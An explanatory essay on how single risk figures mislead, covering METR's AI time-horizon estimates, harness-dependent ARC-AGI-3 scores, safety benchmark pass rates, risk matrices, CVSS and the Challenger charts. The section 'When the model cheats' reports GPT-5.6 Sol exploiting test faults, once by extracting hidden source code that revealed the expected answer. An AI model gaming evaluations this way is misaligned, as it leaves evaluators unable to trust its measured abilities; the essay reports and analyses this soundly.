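Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks. One task, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds, while another, making a program for testing share-trading strategies run much faster, takes eight hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the length of some tasks that had no human time. AI models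 then tried each task about eight times. The researchers converted graded scores to pass or fail using a target based on human performance.

They then fitted a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the task's length for a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any other success rate:

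t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58, which can be used to calculate the horizon for any other success rate.

| Success rate | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Where the figure comes from |
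|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours | Calculated from the curve |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | Published by METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | Published by METR |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

The outer rows were calculated, not measured. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, and a METR researcher has estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range. But all four rows come from the same curve, and someone who wanted to impress or alarm readers would choose a different row from someone who wanted to reassure them.

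Which row matters depends on the use. A firm that can't easily check the model's work needs a success rate well above 80%. A criminal who can run the model 20 times and keep the one attempt that works may care more about the first row. The ranking of two models can also change with the success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes, well behind Claude Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly ahead.

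A model's chance of success on a particular task can also be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a particular job resembles is a better guide to whether GPT-5 can do it than knowing the horizon.

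### How far the figure moves

METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. News reports tend to quote the central estimate to the minute, which is false precision.

The curve has to fit a model's results on tasks from one second to 30 hours long with just two numbers, h and β, so results on short tasks can shift the time horizon in unexpected ways. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, which it had not really done, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The model's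 few failures on trivial tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

Changing the tasks also changed the figures for the same models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of 228 tasks raised Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 to 320 minutes and GPT-5's by 55%, and lowered an early GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In the March analysis, excluding tasks whose contents are public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also corrected a statistical mistake that month, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

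Even the number of hours assigned to a task depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a "four-hour task" here means one that takes a capable newcomer four hours.

These problems matter much less for the long trend. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and o3, from 2025, at 110 minutes, a rise of more than three thousandfold. A twofold error in each figure could not produce that rise. But a risk report is likely to compare one model's figure with a threshold, and the same error can easily put the model on the wrong side.

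### When the model cheats

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same standard set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

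| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have constrained the curve. METR said it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

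Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how much work Sol did as instructed, but it also treats Sol as unable to do tasks on which it may have cheated only because cheating was quicker. Counting it as success measures how often Sol reached the scored result by any means, which is the wrong measure of software skill, though a security officer might want to know it. Leaving the attempts out can bias the result, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest, and the remaining attempts would then be on easier tasks. METR also thought that the wording of the task and the instructions could affect how often a model cheats, so the test's designers may have influenced the rate they measured.

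Although the figures varied by a factor of more than 20, METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. This counts against a simple version of the category claim, because the time horizon did not decide the level. However, OpenAI had an interest in the verdict and supplied the other test scores. It also had the right to approve the text before publication, although METR said that it had changed no conclusions as a result.

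### Two harnesses, two scores

An AI model needs software around it, called a harness, that passes it the task, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much the harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported a best score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another.

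The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. These keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. Testers can also set how much a model reasons before it acts, and the two headline scores came from different settings.

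| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with its memory features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. Much of its trouble with new games was in remembering what it had learnt, though someone who saw only the first column might have concluded that it had trouble learning them.

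OpenAI had made this argument two months earlier about GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the memory features switched on, and recommended testing models with the settings that OpenAI's products use. OpenAI plainly benefits from the higher score, but the argument is good because a test that takes away a model's memory doesn't resemble the way people use the model.

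ARC Prize reported both scores because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with its maker's equipment. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, eight times Sol's score, so the mismatched comparison exaggerated a real advance.

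The higher score is usually the better guide to danger, because people who misuse a model can also use its memory features. But the 99.9% score comes from puzzle games with fixed rules, and applying it to cyberattacks or laboratory work would require another judgement about how similar the tasks are.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Most AI safety tests simplify their results more than any of these. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity levels.

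A pass rate is easy to calculate, hard to dispute and sufficient for some purposes, but it doesn't show how serious the failures are. If one model fails one test in a hundred by giving an insulting answer, and another fails one in a hundred by explaining how to make a poison, both have a pass rate of 99%.

Yu and colleagues want testers to report severity as well as likelihood, to state the uncertainty, and to call a test result an "observed frequency" rather than a probability. They also propose adjusting the result for how often people really make each kind of request:

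Calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper illustrates this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and request rates from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm, which made up 0.05% of the conversations. The calibrated frequency is therefore 0.022 × 0.0005, or about one in 90,000 requests.

Two of Yu and colleagues' four worked results do not follow from their formula. For violence and extremism they report about 0.0115, but a refusal rate of 80.6% and a share of 0.79% give about 0.0015. For sexual content they report 0.0012, but 84.8% and 5.93% give about 0.009. With the corrected figures, the model lets through about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones, instead of about a tenth as many. The errors don't refute the method, and readers can find them only because the paper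 includes the inputs.

Weighting scores by how common each kind of request is has limits too. People who use a public chat service may ask for different things than a company's customers do, so evaluators have to judge how similar the two groups' requests are. Requests for help with a biological weapon are also so rare that weighting by frequency alone would give them almost no influence on the score. The weighting has to include severity at the same time, and the review found few benchmarks with a sound measure of it.

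### Questions to put to a single figure

Most of these choices are hard to see in a finished number, but readers can easily ask about them. The answers below are for the coupling report's figure of "one failure in 20".

- What exactly counted as a failure, and how many cases fell just short? Two slight leaks fell short of the set flow.
- Which trials did the testers leave out, repeat or score again, and did they make the rule before they saw the results? They left none out, but the managers should ask when they set the flow limit.
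- How hard did they try to get the dangerous result? They left the couplings lying still.
- How does the test differ from real use, and has anyone checked whether the difference matters? Nobody tried a coupling at a filling station.
- What would the figure be under the next most reasonable rule? If every leak counted, it would be three in 20, or 15%.
- How wide is the uncertainty, and does it include a value that would change the decision? It is very wide, with the company's limit of 2% near the bottom of the range.
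- If the report compares the figure with another, did both come from the same test, rule and equipment? The old model's 5% needs the same questions before anyone sets a bar for it on a chart.

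## Combining numbers into scores and risk matrices

The coupling company now has a leak rate, but a fitter can also crush a finger while closing the joint, and a hose can burst. The managers cannot afford to fix everything at once, so they want to rank these dangers.

The textbook method ranks risks by expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 10% chance of losing £50,000 has an expected loss of £5,000, and so does a 1% chance of losing £500,000. This method requires a probability for each event and a common unit of loss, and a company may have neither. A risk matrix requires only rough categories. It is a grid with a few levels of likelihood along one side and a few levels of severity along the other, and each cell has a risk level, usually shown as a colour. An assessor who rates a crushed finger as "likely" and "minor" finds the cell where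 the two meet and reads off "medium".

### Why ranks do not multiply

Many organisations number the categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain what is wrong with this. On a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, 4 is twice 2, so multiplication is meaningful. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order, like places in a race. The runner in fourth place did not take twice as long as the runner in second.

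Since order is all that ordinal numbers express, anyone may replace them with other numbers in the same order. Doing so can reverse the products. Suppose a company uses three categories on each scale:

| Numbers for the three categories | Hazard in the middle category on both scales | Hazard with the lowest likelihood and highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

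The hazards are the same in both rows, and so are the words that describe them. Only the labels have changed.

Multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order even when the sizes of the categories are known. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that each likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register stands for a range five times higher than the one before. Suppose severity also rises fivefold at each step, so that ranks 1 to 5 on both scales stand for relative values of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A hazard with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has an expected loss of 1 × 625 = 625, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 has an expected loss of 5 × 25 = 125. Multiplying the ranks gives 5 for the first and 6 for the second, which ranks the smaller risk higher. Adding them gives 6 and 5, the right order, because the ranks act as exponents,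 and adding exponents is the same as multiplying the quantities. But addition works only if a step means the same factor on both scales, and few matrices show whether it does.

Weights can make a score look more carefully thought out than it is. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix with weights of 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for consequence, for which Wall found no explanation. He describes the score as a product of the two weighted ranks, but the numbers in the grid are sums. Multiplying would scale every cell by the same 0.24, so the weights would not change the order. With addition, a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8 and ranks above a negligible event that is highly likely, which scores 2.2. Multiplying their unweighted ranks would give 4 for both.

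Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis, a method for listing the ways a product can fail, multiply three ranks, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Krisper objects that a good detection rank can cut the score sharply without making the hazard less severe. The objection is only partly fair, because a factory reduces the chance of harm when it catches a cracked coupling before shipping it. But a possibly fatal fault ranked 10, 3 and 2 scores 60, while a moderate one ranked 4, 4 and 4 scores 64. The engineers would need a reason beyond the multiplication to accept that order.

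### Three hazards in four cells

A matrix can also mislead people who know the true probabilities and losses. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines this mathematically, and a four-cell grid is enough to show its main results. In this grid, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard above 0.5 on both scales is rated high, one below 0.5 on both is rated low, and the rest are rated medium.

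| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected loss | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |
| B | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 | Medium |
| C | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.03 | Medium |

The matrix gives B a lower level than A even though B's expected loss is larger, which is a ranking error. It also puts B and C in the same cell, although B's expected loss is more than 15 times C's. Cox calls this poor resolution. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

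The figure can sound worse than it is because "unambiguously" is a strict condition. If hazards are spread evenly over the four-cell grid, a reader can be certain of the order only when one hazard is low and the other high, which happens in 12.5% of pairs. But the levels give the right order in about 58% of all pairs, a tie in 37.5% and the wrong order in fewer than 5%. Mistakes like the one about A and B occur in only about one in 50 pairs with one medium and one high hazard.

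Among real hazards, though, severe events tend to be rare and frequent ones mild, because people work hard to prevent disasters and put up with small nuisances. Cox showed that this negative correlation can make a matrix "worse than useless". Suppose the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, with an expected loss of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, with an expected loss of only 0.065. In fact, every low hazard has an expected loss above 0.125, and every medium hazard has one below it. Using the levels to choose between a low and a medium hazard will therefore always give the wrong answer, while tossing a coin will give the right one half the time.

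Negative correlation does not always have this effect. If likelihood and severity add up to 1.2 instead, the hazards fall in the medium and high cells, and every high hazard has a larger expected loss than every medium one. The result depends on where the hazards lie relative to the cuts. To find that out, the company would need the figures it adopted the matrix to avoid using.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked in real data for cases where a risk matrix rates the smaller of two risks higher. They took 12 infections that a patient can catch from donated blood, with Canadian figures for 1987 to 1996, and found a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. Every infection their matrix rated medium nevertheless had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low. They produced reversals only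 by adding invented infections that fitted the general pattern of the data. The matrix did have poor resolution, as its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

Their figures also show a weakness in expected loss, the standard by which critics judge matrices. Vatanpour and his co-authors gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, for a risk of 0.1. They put TT virus in the lowest severity category and gave it a severity of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, for a risk of 3. This makes TT virus 30 times as great a risk as HIV, and few patients would agree. The result depends entirely on the judgement that HIV is 10,000 times as bad as TT virus. If it were judged a million times as bad, HIV would be the greater risk. When somebody has to choose how much worse one harm is than another, expected loss also rests on an assumption, so a matrix that disagrees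 with it is not necessarily wrong.

Krisper retells an example that Cox took from an American military standard, and it raises the same doubt. One vehicle spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small spill is "negligible" and gets a medium rating, while the large one is at least "marginal" and gets a high rating. Over a week, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds. If the concern is soil pollution, the matrix ranks the two in the wrong order. If the concern is fire, the ranking may well be right, because ten pounds of fuel in a single pool could be worse than frequent small spills.

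### Which cells may be red

Cox also asked how to colour a matrix if an organisation does accept expected loss as the standard. *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the Eight to Late blog, sets out his three conditions. Every hazard in a red cell must have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green one. A gradual rise in both likelihood and severity must not lead straight from green to red. Hazards of equal expected loss should share a colour, as far as possible, at the red and green ends.

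These modest conditions rule out most designs. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, because a line of equal expected loss would cross that edge, and some hazards in the green cell would then have a higher expected loss than some in the red cell. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours, and a grid of four cells cannot meet the second condition. A grid of nine equal cells can be coloured in only one way. The least likely row and the least severe column are green, the cell for the most likely and most severe hazards is red, and the other three are yellow.

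Under this result, a hazard with a 20% chance of total loss has to be green because it lies in the least likely row, whereas a hazard at 0.4 on both scales is yellow. The first has the larger expected loss (0.20 against 0.16), so even the best colouring makes ranking errors. Many organisations would also refuse to colour a 20% chance of ruin green, because they weigh a catastrophe more heavily than by its expected loss alone.

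Wall thinks the two axes leave out this fear. In his view, a risk depends on the possible outcomes, their probabilities and how the decision maker feels about them, and the colours are meant to add those feelings. He concludes that colours the decision maker did not choose are meaningless. That goes too far, because a regulator's colours can express the regulator's priorities. But his view suggests an answer to Cox. A company that colours rare catastrophes red breaks Cox's conditions, but it may have a good reason, which it should print beside the matrix.

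Even with good colours, the managers would need more information to decide what to buy. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, showed that working down a priority list can fail to produce the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. A similar problem arises when benefits overlap. Suppose a better seal would prevent ten leaks a year, a heated cover would prevent nine of the same ten, and a new clamp would prevent four others. The seal and the cover are at the top of the list, but together they prevent only ten leaks a year, while the seal and the clamp prevent 14.

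Ratings also depend on how finely users divide the hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in the international standard on risk assessment techniques that users cannot add up the risks in a matrix, so they cannot say how many low risks make a medium one. If the coupling engineers enter leaks in cold, heat, vibration and salt water as four separate risks, each is less likely than leaks overall, and all four may be rated green.

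### What readers make of the grid

Critics had argued about matrices for years before anyone properly tested how people read them. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments about flood risks, with participants who matched the British population by age and sex. In the first, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Readers of the standard matrix got 7.60 right on average and readers of the text 7.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers of a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the severe and likely corner averaged 7.75, and they were the only matrix group that clearly did better than the text group.

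The second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the numbers on the axes. All the participants learnt that each level was five times the one before, but some saw the levels numbered 1 to 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The first group averaged 7.61 and the second 10.39. The effect size, Cohen's f, was 0.41, where by convention 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large. Some questions asked how many times larger one risk was than another, and the second group could almost read those answers off the axis. Without those questions, the effect was still 0.34. Whether people saw a text, a standard matrix or a matrix with growing cells had an effect of only 0.09.

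The labels also helped people who had no matrix. Among those with the fivefold labels and a separate key, readers of the text averaged 10.91 and readers of the standard matrix 10.32. The labels seem to have improved understanding more than the grid did, but even with them people answered only about 58% of the questions correctly. The participants were members of the public looking at one or two risks at a time, and a grid may be more useful to a manager with 40 risks.

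Proto and colleagues tested the effect of colour, which neither experiment above did, in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (2023). In two randomised studies, people chose between ways of reducing a risk or said how much they would pay for one. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group that did this research, reports that people were biased towards measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. The bias was strongest among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use a matrix at work. The centre advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

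Proto and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and their participants were not spending a real budget. But their design is right for testing whether a representation can change a judgement about danger, because the colours varied while the hazards and the reductions stayed the same. The study also makes it harder to believe a common defence of matrices, that experts know better than to take the colours seriously.

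### Scoring flaws in software

Computer security has the same ranking problem on a large scale, because researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of new software vulnerabilities every year. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each one a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical.

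In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions. Four concern how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim must do something, such as click a link. Three concern the harm to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last asks whether the attack affects anything beyond the flawed component. Each answer has a fixed number, and a formula combines these numbers into a score.

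Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, let anyone on the internet read pieces of the memory of a vulnerable server. It was easy to exploit, and it exposed secrets without altering or stopping anything. Its score in version 3.1 works out as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595

Score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

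The 0.56 stands for a "high" loss of confidentiality. If the assessor had chosen "low", worth 0.22, the score would have been 5.3 and the level medium. Heartbleed did get a medium score, 5.0, from the US National Vulnerability Database under version 2, the rules in force at the time. Version 2 counted the loss as only "partial" because attackers could not choose which pieces of memory they got. The database added a note that the leaked memory might contain passwords and encryption keys. The flaw and the evidence about it were the same under both versions, so the difference in level came from the rules. Engineers around the world still hurried to repair their servers despite the medium score.

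In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised the formula for turning ranked answers such as "low" and "high" into numbers and doing arithmetic on them without adequate justification. They also objected that organisations use the result to measure risk, although it was designed to describe technical severity. FIRST abandoned this kind of formula in version 4.0, published in November 2023. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare typical members, put the groups in order and fitted that order to the familiar scale. The origin of the new scores is clearer because they record expert opinion about which flaws are worse. They still give only an order, so a score of 8 does not mean that a flaw is twice as bad as one that scores 4.

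Assessors can disagree even when they use a fixed questionnaire. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2023) reports a survey of 196 people who use the system, in which participants disagreed on particular questions even for very common kinds of flaw. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again a few months later, 68% gave severity ratings that differed from their own earlier ones. Most participants knew about problems with the system and still found it useful. A published score of 7.5 is therefore more precise than many assessors could reproduce, and a small change in the score can move a flaw near a boundary into another severity level.

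The main alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which FIRST also runs, instead uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that somebody will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. In a comparison from late 2023, FIRST examined how well two simple policies would have worked on about 139,000 vulnerabilities, of which attackers exploited about 3,850 in the following month.

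| Policy | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws fixed | Exploited flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 (82%) | 686 |
| Fix every flaw with at least a 10% chance of exploitation | 3,735 | 2,435 (63%) | 1,417 |

The second policy involves less than a twentieth of the work but misses twice as many of the flaws that attackers used. The comparison also favours the prediction model, because FIRST built it to forecast exploitation and the severity score was not meant for that. A probability of exploitation also leaves out how much harm an attack would do. An attack on a hospital's test server can be as likely as one on its patient records. Some teams try to account for harm by multiplying the probability by the CVSS score, which again means multiplying by a rank.

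CVSS remains in wide use in 2026, but a security team may find four signals for a single flaw: a version 3.1 score, a version 4.0 score, a probability of exploitation, and an entry in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Governments have given more weight to evidence that a flaw has been exploited. In 2021 the American cybersecurity agency set up the catalogue and ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines, though it also kept an earlier rule that set deadlines for vulnerabilities rated critical or high. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, whatever their severity score.

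### A grid to argue over

One reason matrices are popular despite their unfavourable mathematics is that people often use them mainly to discuss risks, and only secondarily to rank them. Silvia Jordan, Lene Jørgensen and Hermann Mitterhofer studied this use in *Performing Risk and the Project* (2013), which follows the risk maps of a petroleum industry project shared by several organisations. A risk map is a matrix on which a project team plots its dangers as points. The researchers describe the maps as "mediating instruments" that people with different interests used to negotiate over what mattered, keep up their commitment to the project and build confidence that it was making progress.

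The vagueness that Cox criticises can be an advantage here. A drilling engineer and a finance officer have no common unit for a stuck valve and a late payment, but they can argue about whether one point belongs above another, and learn from the argument what the other is afraid of. Vatanpour and colleagues defend matrices on similar grounds. They write that building one can lead operational staff to think about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. They add that the result should inform a decision but never determine it. Cox is less hostile to matrices than his followers are. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells professional software, quotes him as allowing that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together, though he warns that the opposite may be common in practice.

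This defence works for the people who took part in the discussion, but it fails when the matrix is passed on to others. A director who receives the finished map sees where the points ended up but cannot tell that the engineer and the finance officer never agreed about one of them. The defence also fails when a colour automatically releases money or stops work, because the organisation is then relying on the matrix as a ranking, and it has to meet the standards for one.

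The map in the petroleum project also helped people believe in the project's progress, which is valuable if the project is going well. But a map can be just as reassuring when a project is not going well. In the Danish signalling programme, an orderly list of accepted risks gave people a false sense of security. Evidence that people found a matrix helpful in meetings doesn't show whether their confidence was justified. To find out, someone has to compare the points on the map with what later went wrong.

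The coupling company can keep the conversation and lose less information by writing the estimates beside each point. Suppose the fitters say that somebody traps a finger every week, and the engineers think it happens twice a year. On a five-step scale, both groups may choose "likely" and appear to agree. If the point is labelled "weekly (fitters), twice a year (engineers)", the managers can see that the estimates differ 26-fold, and could settle the disagreement by checking the accident book.

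## Drawing the chart

The coupling engineers have two leak rates to show the managers, 1.25% for the new model and 5% for the old one. They can chart these results in three ways that are all correctly labelled but give different impressions. If they draw the leak rates as bars, the old model's bar is four times as tall as the new one's. If they draw the share of couplings that held, 98.75% and 95%, the bars look almost the same. If they then start the axis at 94%, the new model's bar is 4.75 times as tall as the old one's, so the new coupling looks nearly five times as good.

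None of these charts shows how uncertain the figures are. For one failure in 80, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.03% to 6.8%. An error bar showing this interval on the new model's result would extend above both the company's 2% limit and the old model's bar.

### Deaths by the day and by the week

In 1854 cholera killed hundreds of people around Broad Street in London. The physician John Snow traced the outbreak to a water pump, and the parish removed its handle on 8 September. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, a chapter on how graphics help or hinder decisions, Edward Tufte (1997) totals the deaths by week and by day. The weekly totals fall from 458 just before the removal to 112 just after it, so the removal appears to have caused the drop. The daily totals show that deaths were already falling fast and kept falling at much the same rate. When Tufte starts the weeks two days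 later, to allow for the time between drinking the water and dying, the false effect in the weekly totals looks even stronger.

Snow was right that water carried the disease, so the weekly chart would have been bad evidence for a true conclusion. His map of the deaths had another gap. It marked each death but not how many people lived in each street, so a cluster of deaths could simply mean that more people lived there. Snow partly addressed this in his text by giving death rates for some areas. William Playfair, a pioneer of statistical graphics, also made the relevant comparison hard to see when he drew wages and wheat prices as separate series. datavis.ca, a website on the history of graphics, redraws them as a ratio, which shows directly how much work it took to buy the wheat.

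Tufte also describes a lawsuit that claimed damages based on a dip in a company's revenue in 1982. The dip appears if the years run from July to June, but not if they run from January to December. He advises plotting the detailed data when in doubt, and thinks a careful reader should assume that a presenter with a computer has tried many charts and kept the most favourable one.

### The case against launching Challenger

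The best-known dispute about charting a risk concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, were supposed to seal each joint at ignition, but cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap.

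On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learnt that the temperature would be well below freezing overnight and probably 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C) at launch. They prepared 13 charts, some handwritten, and faxed them to NASA. They recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

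The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident records the telephone conference that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold rings would seal late. On the 53°F flight a year earlier, hot gas had blown past two primary rings and left grease "black just like coal". Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer, then overruled their engineers and recommended launching. In their new statement, they called the temperature data inconclusive.

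Tufte thinks the charts presented the engineers' case poorly. They gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier flights, and no chart plotted damage against temperature. One listed how far soot had spread around the joints, up to 110 degrees of arc on the cold flight and 30 to 40 degrees on the warm one, but the flights' temperatures were on a different chart. The charts also left out the flights without damage, so a reader could not tell from them whether cold made any difference.

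The Commission's report shows the effect of this omission with two graphs. The first plots only the seven flights on which O-rings suffered erosion, heating or escaping gas. These flights are spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The second adds the flights without trouble, all at 66°F or above. The table gives the same record, counted in several ways.

| Flights counted | Colder flights with O-ring trouble | Warmer flights with O-ring trouble | Chance of this if temperature made no difference |
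|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seven with trouble, split at 65°F | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | No comparison possible |
| All 24, split at 65°F | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 304 |
| All 24, split at 61°F | 3 of 3 | 4 of 21 | 1 in 58 |
| All except the coldest, split at 65°F | 3 of 3 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 89 |

The last column gives the chance that all the colder flights would be among the troubled ones if trouble occurred at random. These figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because people chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. The split at 61°F comes from the Commission's findings, as printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The chance is about five times as high with that split as with the split at 65°F, although both use the same 24 flights.

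The graph of seven flights probably dates from after the accident, because nobody could have plotted it from charts that gave the temperatures of only two. Many accounts, however, say that the people in the conference looked at it, including the introduction to a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, which Cherry reprints in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students. Two rings were damaged on the 75°F flight, which gave the seven points a rough U shape. Cherry speculates that if only one had been damaged, people might have seen a downward slope and reached the right answer, even though it was the wrong graph to use.

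*Carter Racing*, a business school exercise by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, presents the same data as a series of engine failures in a racing car. Groups must decide whether to race on a cold day, and they get a graph that shows only the failures. Teachers report that most groups choose to race and few ask about the races without failures. This is classroom experience, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that people can overlook the missing data even without pressure from a space agency.

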